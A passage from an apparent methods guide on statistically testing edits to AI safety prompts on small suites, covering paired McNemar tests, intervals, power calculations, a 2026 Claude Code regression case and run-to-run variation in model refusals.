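The exact test has a guarantee that the mid-p test lacks, and the difference in power between them shrinks as the suite grows. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the exact test detected real changes only about three percentage points less often than the mid-p test. On a few dozen items, the mid-p test is the better default. The team should choose a test before it sees the results, since five fixes with no breaks are significant under the mid-p test but not under the exact test.

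### Testing harmful and harmless requests separately

All six fixes in the example are harmful requests that the model now refuses, and both breaks are harmless requests that it no longer answers. Separate tests give a different picture from the overall one:

| Items | Fixes | Breaks | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 harmful requests | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 20 harmless requests | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
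| All 50 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |

The overall test counts the two breaks against the six fixes, which weakens the evidence that the model refuses harmful requests more often. A possible rise in over-refusal also can't be seen in this test or in the overall pass rate. An edit with six fixes among the harmful requests and six breaks among the harmless ones would have an overall p-value of 1, even though it changed the model's behavior on 12 items.

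The p-value of 0.50 is the lowest that two discordant items can produce, so the test could not have found a significant difference in over-refusal. The result is therefore no reassurance that over-refusal isn't a problem.

Counting the changes by direction gives clearer evidence of whether the edit had any effect. All eight discordant items moved from an answer to a refusal. If the edit had not affected the model's readiness to refuse, each item would have been equally likely to move either way, and a split of eight to zero has a p-value of 0.008. If the team had planned this test, it would have good evidence that the new prompt makes the model refuse more. It is much less certain that the model has also become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

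Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If the edit changed nothing and each of two independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 9.75%. The Bonferroni correction restores the 5% limit by dividing it between the tests, so each p-value must be 0.025 or lower. The Holm correction gives the same protection but is less strict after the first significant result. It multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of tests, the next lowest by one fewer, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is below the one before it to match. *LLMAdBench* (2026) applies the Holm correction to families of McNemar tests.

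With either correction, the result for harmful requests just misses significance at the 5% level. Its adjusted p-value is 0.0625, and a seventh fix would have lowered it to 0.031. With the mid-p test, six fixes are enough to give an adjusted value of 0.031. There is a good case for the mid-p test here, because the exact test is already conservative before any correction. For suites of 10 to 30 pairs, Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 0.9% and never exceeded 2.8%. Two such tests without correction would therefore give a false alarm at most about 5.5% of the time. The evidence that the new prompt improved refusals is borderline, and a team should not settle the question by choosing a correction after seeing the results.

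Correction also makes the team more likely to miss real changes. That is acceptable when the team is claiming an improvement. But the team can reasonably leave a check on over-refusal uncorrected, because a false alarm only means looking more closely at a few replies, while a missed rise in over-refusal affects users.

These corrections cover a few planned tests. They do not work for a difference that somebody found by splitting the results by topic, language or request length after a disappointing overall result, because the number of splits that person might have tried is unknown. *FutureBench* handles this by naming one primary test in advance and labelling the others exploratory. Running a series of edited prompts against the same suite creates a similar problem on a larger scale.

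### An interval for the difference

A confidence interval shows how large the change might be, which a p-value does not. The simplest interval for a paired difference is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error calculated above, which gives −3 to +19 points for the example. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for medical statisticians, warns that this method often has coverage below its nominal level and describes a better one by Robert Newcombe.

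Newcombe's method starts from the Wilson interval for each prompt. Let p be a measured pass rate, l and u its Wilson limits, and D the new rate minus the old. Then

lower limit = D − √[ (p(new) − l(new))² − 2φ (p(new) − l(new)) (u(old) − p(old)) + (u(old) − p(old))² ]

upper limit = D + √[ (u(new) − p(new))² − 2φ (u(new) − p(new)) (p(old) − l(old)) + (p(old) − l(old))² ]

The φ term is an estimate of the correlation between the two prompts' results, and it narrows the interval when they agree on many items. It comes from the four counts, with half the number of items subtracted as a correction:

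φ = (39 × 3 − 6 × 2 − 25) / √(45 × 5 × 41 × 9) = 0.28

If the first part, 39 × 3 − 6 × 2, lies between zero and half the number of items, φ is zero. If it is negative, the method makes no subtraction. The results for the example are:

| Items | Change in pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 harmful requests | +20 points | +3 to +37 |
| 20 harmless requests | −10 points | −29 to +8 |
| All 50 | +8 points | −4 to +20 |

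The interval for harmless requests is the most useful line for the team. It shows that the new prompt could have raised over-refusal by as much as 29 points or lowered it by as much as 8. For comparison, StatsDirect's *Paired Proportions* analyzes 50 samples tested for tuberculosis with two laboratory methods. The methods disagreed on 14 samples, with 12 favoring one method and two favoring the other. The difference was 20 points, with an interval of 6 to 33 points and a p-value of 0.013. A suite of 50 can produce a clear result, but only if the change is large and mostly in one direction.

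A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the new prompt is better. With a uniform prior over the four cells of the table, the share of discordant items that are fixes has a Beta(7, 3) posterior. The probability that this share exceeds one half is 91%. The remaining 9% is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value of 0.18, so the two analyses express the same evidence differently. The 91% depends on the prior, under which a large effect in either direction is plausible before any data are seen.

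### How the intervals perform on small suites

Bowyer and colleagues extended their simulations to paired comparisons. They drew the two models' true pass rates independently from a uniform distribution. They drew the correlation between the models from a distribution that favored positive values, since two models tend to find the same questions hard. For each item, they drew two correlated values, one per model, from normal curves centered to give each model its true pass rate, and counted each value above zero as a pass. They used the same four suite sizes as before.

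Their Bayesian interval uses the same weighting and resampling as their model for families of related items, but estimates two pass rates and a correlation from the four counts. Its coverage stayed close to nominal at every suite size. On small suites, coverage was well below nominal for both the paired interval based on the normal curve and the bootstrap. A simpler Bayesian method that ignored the pairing was a reasonable substitute, though its intervals were wider than necessary.

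As in the simulations of a single pass rate, the data matched the Bayesian method's priors. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of the true rates, the Bayesian interval's coverage still approached the nominal level at least as quickly as the normal-curve interval's did. The two methods had very similar coverage when the two true rates were equal, and the Bayesian advantage appeared as the gap between the rates grew. The normal-curve interval is therefore less reliable for estimating the size of a real change than for judging whether there was one. Bowyer and colleagues did not compare their method with Newcombe's, which is easier to compute and also avoids the main faults of the normal-curve formula.

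The paired bootstrap resamples whole items, keeping both results for each. On a small suite, it can make a change look significant when the evidence is weak. With four fixes and no breaks in 50 items, the exact p-value is 0.125, but only 1.5% of resamples contain none of the fixes, so the middle 95% of the differences lies entirely above zero. If there are no discordant items, the bootstrap interval again has zero width. Newcombe's method instead gives an interval of −7 to +7 points when both prompts pass the same 45 of 50 items.

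### Graded scores and related items

Some graders give partial credit, for example half a point when an assistant refuses a harmful request but reveals some of the information. A permutation test can use such scores, but the McNemar test cannot. If the two prompts are equivalent, the difference between their scores on any item was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The permutation test calculates the total difference for every combination of signs and counts how many totals are at least as extreme as the observed one.

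Suppose five items changed, by +1, +1, +½, +½ and −½, for a total of 2.5 points. Of the 32 combinations of signs, four give a total of 2.5 or more and four give −2.5 or less, so the p-value is 8/32, or 0.25. With pass/fail scores, the same procedure reproduces the exact McNemar test. It also works for a difference in F1 scores, if the team recomputes F1 for each combination of items on which the two prompts' verdicts could be swapped.

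Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap for graded scores, based on simulations with hundreds of items. It is convenient at that size because it gives an interval for almost any measure. With a few dozen items, the permutation test is safer for deciding whether there was a change, and a bootstrap interval is only a rough guide that is probably too narrow.

All these tests assume that the items are independent. If the six fixes were six wordings of one request, the team would in effect have seen only one fix, and the p-value of 0.031 would be invalid. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired comparisons, computed from each item's difference in score between the two prompts. For a small suite, it is simpler to average the differences within each family of related items and run the permutation test on the averages.

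### Software

The exact test requires only a binomial calculator. StatsDirect publishes short R code for the exact test, the mid-p test and Newcombe's interval, and warns that R's own McNemar function instead uses an approximation with a continuity correction. Fagerland and colleagues found that approximation as cautious as the exact test.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library of the same name for comparing evaluation results. The library reads a table in which each row gives an item, a model and a score. To compare prompts, a team can put the prompt version in the model column. The library offers a permutation test, a bootstrap test and the McNemar test, which is exact for fewer than 25 discordant items and uses a continuity correction otherwise. It can also apply the Holm correction across a set of comparisons. Its paired tests come with a bootstrap interval, which on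 a few dozen items may exclude zero even when the exact test is not significant. A team with a small suite should therefore take the p-value from the library and compute Newcombe's interval separately.

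## How large a change a small suite can detect

In the 50-item example, the new prompt's eight-point gain had a p-value of 0.29. Either the edit does little, or 50 items are too few to confirm a gain of that size. To judge which is more likely, the team needs to know the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a true change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and the smallest true change that a test detects with that probability is its minimum detectable effect. For the exact McNemar test with 50 items, the minimum detectable effect is about 15 points at best, so the test would usually miss a true eight-point gain.

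### Deriving the sample size

Each fix scores +1, each break −1 and every other item 0, so the average score is the change in the pass rate. The true change, δ, is the fix rate minus the break rate, and the true share of discordant items, ψ, is the fix rate plus the break rate. The squared scores average ψ, so the variance of the scores is ψ − δ². If the edit makes no difference, δ is zero and the variance is ψ.

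With n items, a two-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires a measured change of at least 1.96 √(ψ/n). For the measured change to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true change has to lie 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center:

δ = 1.96 √(ψ/n) + 0.84 √((ψ − δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [ 1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²) ]² / δ²

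SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics package, attributes this formula to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor. For a gain of 10 points with 20% of items discordant, the two terms in the brackets are 0.877 and 0.367, and the result is 155 items. Other cases work out as follows:

| True gain | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,742 | 2,614 |
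| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 234 |
| 15 points | – | 68 | 103 |
| 20 points | – | 37 | 57 |

The empty cells are impossible combinations, because a gain can't exceed the share of items that change. When δ is small, n is close to 7.85 ψ/δ². Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes about four times as many items, while halving the share of items that change roughly halves the number needed.

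The same approximation gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2.8 √(ψ/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that this minimum therefore depends on the particular comparison as well as the suite. In that study of video question answering, a 3.0-point gain from one technique was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed fewer answers. Likewise, a gain from a narrow edit to one clause of a safety prompt is easier to detect than the same net gain from a complete rewrite.

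A team can estimate ψ from its own records by counting how many items changed after earlier edits. For the students in Lee and Kahng's experiment, the average was 16% to 21% of items. In the 50-item example, ψ is 16%.

Kotawala tested the formula on three real pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. Random samples of the recommended size gave a significant McNemar result 80% to 83% of the time. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions under assumptions equivalent to about 11% discordant items, and suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. That is still too few for the smallest gaps. Kotawala also made 40 comparisons of open-weight models on public benchmarks, and all seven with a gap of two points or less had too few questions for 80% power, although one of the benchmarks has more than 10,000.

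Some popular calculators, including G*Power and a function in R's "pwr" package, are designed for two separate groups. Users may try to adapt the result to paired data by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the prompts' scores. Kotawala shows that this gives about half the required number of items when the two rates are close. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

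The other mistake is to count related items as independent. Correcting for this multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of related items and ρ is now the correlation between changes within a family. In one comparison on a benchmark with 14 subjects, two models differed mainly in certain subjects, and accounting for this raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

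### The exact power of the 50-item example

Suppose the true rates in the example are 12% fixes and 4% breaks, the same as the team measured. A power formula derived in the same way is

power = Φ[ (δ√n − 1.96 √ψ) / √(ψ − δ²) ]

where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given value. With δ = 0.08, ψ = 0.16 and n = 50, it gives Φ(−0.56), or 29%. The true power of the exact McNemar test is only 17%.

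To calculate the exact figure, the team multiplies the probability of each possible number of discordant items by the chance of a significant result given that number, then adds up the products. On average, eight items would change, but the number varies between samples of 50 items. There is a 17% chance of fewer than six changes, in which case no result can be significant. With eight changes, the result is significant only if all are fixes. Each change has a 75% chance of being a fix, so the chance of that is 0.75⁸, or 10%. With nine changes, the result can be significant with one break, and the chance rises to 30%.

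The normal approximation replaces these jumps with a smooth curve. It also assumes a false alarm rate of 5%, whereas the exact test's rate is 0.8% when eight items change. The less strict mid-p test has a power of 26%, so most of the gap comes from the exact test's strictness. SAS describes Connor's formula as generally underestimating power slightly, but the formula greatly overestimates the power of an exact test with so few discordant items.

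The gap shrinks as more items change. Fagerland and colleagues found that, for a 25-point difference, the exact test needed an average of 49 pairs for 80% power and the mid-p test needed 43. They warn against planning a study from these averages because the number needed depends heavily on the pass rates. For the rates in the example, Connor's formula gives 194 items, nearly four times as many as the team has.

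Testing each error type separately leaves even fewer items per test. If the new prompt truly fixes 20% of harmful requests and breaks none, a test on 30 harmful requests has 57% power. If it raises over-refusal by 10 points, a test on 20 harmless requests detects the rise about 1% of the time. The rise would have to be about 37 points for that test to reach 80% power. Showing that an edit does no harm therefore requires a different kind of test.

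*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a similar case from software engineering. Rewording the feedback appeared to raise one model's success rate by 27.6 points on 36 tasks, each run 13 times. Repeated runs reduce noise from the model's inconsistency but do not add tasks, and the minimum detectable effect was still 34.9 points. The study treats the gain as an estimate that it could neither confirm nor rule out. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a testing tool for AI agents that counts a non-significant result as a pass only if the test had enough power, and otherwise as inconclusive.

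The 17% figure is the power of a 50-item suite if the true rates are 12% and 4%, not evidence that the edit works. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against computing power from an observed effect, because the result only restates the p-value. A team should choose the size of change for the power calculation before it runs the test. One option is the smallest gain that would justify releasing the edit, but *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) warns that this may be larger than the likely true effect. Estimates from small pilot tests also tend to be too large, since people follow up the pilots that look promising. Measurements of earlier edits on a larger set of items are a better guide to the likely effect.

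### Why significant gains are too large

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 50 items, the exact test requires at least six more fixes than breaks, so any significant gain is at least 12 points. If the true gain is eight points, every significant gain overstates it.

Gelman and Carlin measure the distortion in two ways. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. The table below gives exact calculations for the 50-item suite with 16% of items discordant, where the average change is calculated without regard to direction.

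| True fixes and breaks | True gain | Chance of a significant result | Average significant change | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% and 7% | 2 points | 3% | 15 points | 13% |
| 10% and 6% | 4 points | 5% | 15 points | 2% |
| 12% and 4% | 8 points | 17% | 16 points | under 0.1% |
| 14% and 2% | 12 points | 45% | 17 points | under 0.1% |
| 16% and 0% | 16 points | 83% | 18 points | 0% |

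The average significant change is between 15 and 18 points whether the true gain is two points or 16, so its size is very weak evidence of how good the edit is. The direction is more reliable, because a noticeable share of significant results point the wrong way only when the true gain is tiny, and significant results are rare in that case. But a team that tests many nearly useless edits will eventually get some significant results. If the true gain is two points, about one in eight of those results would lead the team to believe that a slightly better prompt was worse.

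Gelman and Carlin found the same general pattern for normally distributed estimates. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%. At 80% power, significant estimates are only 12% too large on average. In their main example, a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well under one point. Even if it were one point, significant results from a survey of that size would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% would have the wrong sign.

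Larger test sets have the same problem when gains are small. Card and colleagues simulated a two-point improvement on 500 items, 10% of which only one of the two systems got right. Power was about 25%, and the significant results overstated the improvement by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

Researchers disagree about whether these two measures are useful. Lakens (2025) argues in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* that they don't help people design studies or interpret results. Lakens calls the sign error incoherent, partly because it assumes that no effect is ever exactly zero, and prefers to teach people about the smallest effect that can be significant. Gelman replied that the measures explain what goes wrong when people select results by significance, and still recommends them for that purpose. Both accept that such selection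 inflates effect estimates. For a team with a small suite, Lakens's approach gives the same warning and is simpler, since the 12-point threshold in the example takes one line of arithmetic.

The distortion comes from selecting significant results, so a team avoids this bias in its records if it records the measured change and its interval for every edit, significant or not. A team that announces only its significant gains can expect most of them to shrink on new items and some to lose significance. If the true change equals a measured change that just reached the 5% level, a second test of the same size has about a 50% chance of reaching that level again.

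### Are 20 to 50 items enough for early edits?

In January 2026, Anthropic advised teams to start with 20 to 50 items, arguing that early changes to an AI agent often have effects large enough for a small suite to detect. It also argued that waiting for hundreds of items delays testing and that suites become harder to build later.

The statistical part of this argument is correct if the effects are large enough. If an edit breaks nothing, the exact test needs six fixes to reach significance. The edit must fix seven or eight items on average to produce at least six fixes in 80% of samples. That is a gain of about 37 points on 20 items, 25 points on 30 and 15 points on 50. The mid-p test needs only five fixes, which lowers the 50-item figure to 13 points. All of these figures are higher if the edit also breaks some items.

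Card and colleagues found a similar number for WNLI, a public language test with 147 items. The best model scored 94.5%, and they estimated that a new model would have to beat it by 5.3 points, or about eight items, for 80% power. Reported improvements on the test averaged 1.7 points.

Some early edits to safety prompts have effects large enough for a small suite to detect. In the *PsychoSafe* results, adding a safety prompt raised correct refusals by 19.5 points. If the prompt broke no refusals that were already correct, a suite of 50 harmful requests would almost certainly detect the change, while a suite of 30 would detect it just over half the time. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the paired test with a hypothetical suite of 20 items, on which one method fixes eight and breaks one. The gain is 35 points, and the exact p-value is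 0.039.

Other early edits change too few verdicts for a small suite to detect. In Lee and Kahng's experiment, the students' edits changed an average of three or four verdicts out of 20. An edit that changed that many could not have produced a significant result, even if every change had been a fix. A professional team may make bigger changes than novices, but this is one of the few direct measurements of how much people's edits alter a model's verdicts.

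A small suite can detect a change in harmful compliance more easily than a change in over-refusal. A new safety prompt may stop a model from complying with many harmful requests at once, but if the model already answers most harmless requests correctly, the prompt tends to break only a few of those answers. Changes in the combined score are even harder to detect. In *PsychoSafe*, that score rose by only 2.7 points, and detecting the gain with 80% power would take at least 1,600 items with the same mix of requests.

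Anthropic accepts that more mature agents may need larger and harder suites to detect smaller effects. On a fixed suite, no edit can show a significant improvement on the exact test once fewer than six items fail, because an edit can only fix items that are failing. The new prompt in the example passes 45 of the 50 items. If the team adopts it, the next edit could fix all five remaining failures and break nothing, but the improvement would be significant only on the mid-p test.

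As a prompt improves, fewer easy failures remain, and each edit tends to gain less. Smaller gains are harder to confirm, as *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) shows in tests where a second language model revised the first one's answers. In one comparison on about 200 difficult science questions, 16 changes went in one direction and seven in the other, a difference of 4.5 points with a p-value of 0.095. A test designed to detect a difference of that size, with the same share of discordant items, would need about 440 questions. Another comparison on the same questions had 45 changes against 16, a difference of 14.6 points with a p-value of 0.0003.

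Starting with 20 to 50 items is therefore sound advice, as long as the team doesn't treat a non-significant result as proof that an edit failed. A small suite is also useful without a significance test. If the assistant gives dangerous instructions on even one item, the team has found a real failure, and reading the reply may show how to correct the prompt. The team needs more items to measure whether the correction helps in general.

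### The Claude Code incident of April 2026

A system prompt edit that reduced the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed several weeks of testing. The edit instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the evaluations the company chose had shown no regressions, and it released the edit on April 16, 2026, with a new model, Opus 4.7.

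Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, and Anthropic traced the problems to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a length limit added to the system prompt. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a wider range of tests than before. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower because of the length limit, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

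InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the original suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop. That is plausible, but a suite can be too narrow in two ways. It may lack coverage, with none of the tasks that the edit makes worse, in which case adding more tasks of the same kinds would not help. Or it may contain the right kinds of tasks but too few of them, so the test has low power.

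Anthropic does not report how many items either set contained, how many times it ran them, or whether the evaluation that showed the drop was new. It also does not say whether 3% means three percentage points or 3% of the previous score. If it means three points and 10% of items were discordant, 80% power would take 870 items, and a 50-item suite would detect the drop about one time in 40. If it means 3% of a pass rate of 80%, the drop is 2.4 points and 80% power would take about 1,360 items. Low power could therefore explain the miss, but nobody outside the company can tell from the published information whether it did.

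The drop is also uncertain. Anthropic reports it for one evaluation in a set of unknown size, and if the set was large, one such drop could occur by chance. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, although the two results are not fully independent because they come from the same evaluation. Removing the instruction was still reasonable, since users were already reporting worse results and restoring the old wording had little downside.

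The incident concerned coding quality, and Anthropic reports no effect on refusals, so it is not evidence about how often edits to safety prompts go wrong. But a team testing a safety prompt can make the same statistical mistake of concluding that there are no regressions because its tests found no significant ones. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. For changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, it will also add a waiting period and a gradual release. A broader suite improves coverage, but it raises the power to detect a problem with one kind of task only if it includes enough items of that kind.

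## Variation between runs of the same prompt

In the 50-item example, eight items gave different results under the two prompts. Some of those differences may be unrelated to the edit, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time it runs. This variation, called prediction noise, was part of the uncertainty in every test so far. A team can measure it by rerunning the suite and reduce it by averaging several trials per item.

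### Random sampling

A model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software draws the next token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that at T = 1 the first token has a 70% chance of starting a refusal and a 30% chance of starting an answer. At T = 0.5, the chance of a refusal is 84%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. At "temperature zero", the software takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

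Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single random draw near the start can determine whether the model refuses. A team that runs its own model can repeat the same draws by fixing the seed, which is the starting value of the random number generator that produces them.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Identical requests often get different replies even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

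The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to such a large number changes nothing, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from a huge number of additions, and doing them in a different order changes the scores' last digits.

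Thinking Machines found that the order of additions changes when a language model generates text because the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, changes. Programs on a graphics chip (GPU) divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Another common explanation is that the GPU's parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was exactly the same each time. *Detent* (2026) adds that caching and scheduling can also affect the order, because they change how the server splits a request into steps.

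Hardware also affects results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the 12 setups. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for a model of similar size that does not reason at length. Small numerical differences have more chances to change the text in a long chain of reasoning. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on this test disappeared for all four models.

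A rounding difference changes a token only if the two best candidates are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the scores of the top two tokens were closest. Such rare changes add up over a whole reply. In a separate test on mathematics problems, 53.8% of replies differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes, although a reply can change its wording without changing its verdict.

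Rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities over repeated runs and found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. Borderline requests, where a refusal and an answer are both likely, are therefore the most exposed to variation from both rounding and sampling.

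### Batch-invariant inference and hosted models

Batch-invariant inference uses GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, all 1,000 replies in the Feynman test were identical. Replies are guaranteed to match only on the same hardware and software versions. At temperatures above zero, the team must also fix the seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this option in SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

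Making output deterministic slows generation. In Thinking Machines' own test, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang. Other users' requests can also slow down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required deterministic output cut the speed of the whole batch of 11 by 56%.

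Newer methods add less running time. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, so that the ordinary GPU programs always add numbers in the same order. This increased running time by 5.4% to 6.9%, while the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular program for running models, more than doubled it. For a suite of a few dozen items, even a doubling is practical if the team runs the model itself.

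Teams that use a hosted model usually can't make its output deterministic. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that hosted interfaces don't guarantee deterministic output, and they quote the warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Some hosted reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting, so teams can't even choose greedy decoding. They can still repeat each item and measure how much the results vary.

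### How often refusals change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation for refusals. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

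Across all 20 configurations, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one verdict, depending on the model. That figure mixes the effects of temperature and seed. The table shows the share of requests whose verdict changed across the five seeds at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
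| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

These figures count a request if even one of its five replies got a different verdict, so they are higher than a team would see on a single rerun. Larsen also reports the average number of replies that matched a request's most common verdict. Together, the two sets of figures imply that two single runs would disagree on roughly 2% to 6% of requests at temperature zero and 6% to 13% at temperature one. On a suite of 50 such requests, one to three verdicts would change at temperature zero and three to seven at temperature one, with no edit to the prompt.

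The share of requests that change verdict also depends on how the team scores partial compliance. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed verdict across the 20 configurations when partial compliance was a separate verdict. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as a refusal. Stability also varied by topic. In a breakdown by keyword, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same verdict.

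Part of the variation comes from the grader. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, and the grader still gave mixed verdicts on nine of those. At least nine of that model's 81 changes of verdict at temperature zero are therefore grader noise. The number is probably higher, because this check covers only requests with five identical replies. For Llama, the grader gave mixed verdicts on one of 643 such requests. Larsen could not run the check on the other two models, so the figures for temperature zero mix variation in the replies with grader noise in unknown proportions.

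Larsen warns that larger or closed models may behave differently. The tests used no system prompt, and a clear safety prompt could make borderline verdicts more or less stable. The requests were plain, without the disguises attackers use.

A retest of a commercial model suggests that variation between runs is not limited to small models. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models engineering problems with no valid answer, such as the stresses in a disk that spins faster than its bursting speed. Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks on the first run and 8 on a retest, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts matched. The totals were close because changes in the two directions nearly canceled out. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 15 of the 18 verdicts matched.

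Rejecting an impossible design is a different task from refusing a harmful request, and 18 items is a very small sample. Opus 5 was also unusually inconsistent on these disks. The newer Opus 5.5 rejected all 18 in its only reported run, and a model that nearly always makes the same decision has little prediction noise.

### Data variance and prediction variance

Suppose two suites both have a pass rate of 80%. In the first, 80% of the items always pass and the rest always fail. In the second, every item passes on 80% of trials. A single run can't distinguish them, but on a rerun every item in the first suite would get the same result as before, while many items in the second would get a different one.

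The law of total variance expresses this difference. Let pᵢ be the probability that item i passes on a given trial, and p the average of these probabilities. Then

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The left side is the total variance of a single pass/fail result. The first term on the right is the data variance, which comes from differences between items. The second is the prediction variance, which comes from the model's inconsistency between runs of the same item. The total variance of 0.16 is all data variance in the first suite and all prediction variance in the second.

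The same law applies to the difference between two prompts. The data variance is then the variance of pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(old), and the prediction variance is the sum of the two prompts' prediction variances. If the team runs K trials per item under each prompt and averages them, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n ]

Pairing reduces the data variance but not the prediction variance, which only repeated trials reduce. The two methods therefore work best together, as Wang shows by adding averaged trials to the HumanEval comparison:

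| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged trials | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged trials | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise on many public benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The gap was wider when the two models were closely related. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive stages of training raised the difference from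 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

Two prompts on the same model also form a closely related pair, so a team may gain as much from averaging over trials. But Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and an edit to a safety prompt can affect results differently. If a new clause makes the model refuse a category of requests it used to answer, the change is large on those items and zero elsewhere. This variation between items is data variance, which more trials will not reduce.

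### Repeated trials in the 50-item example

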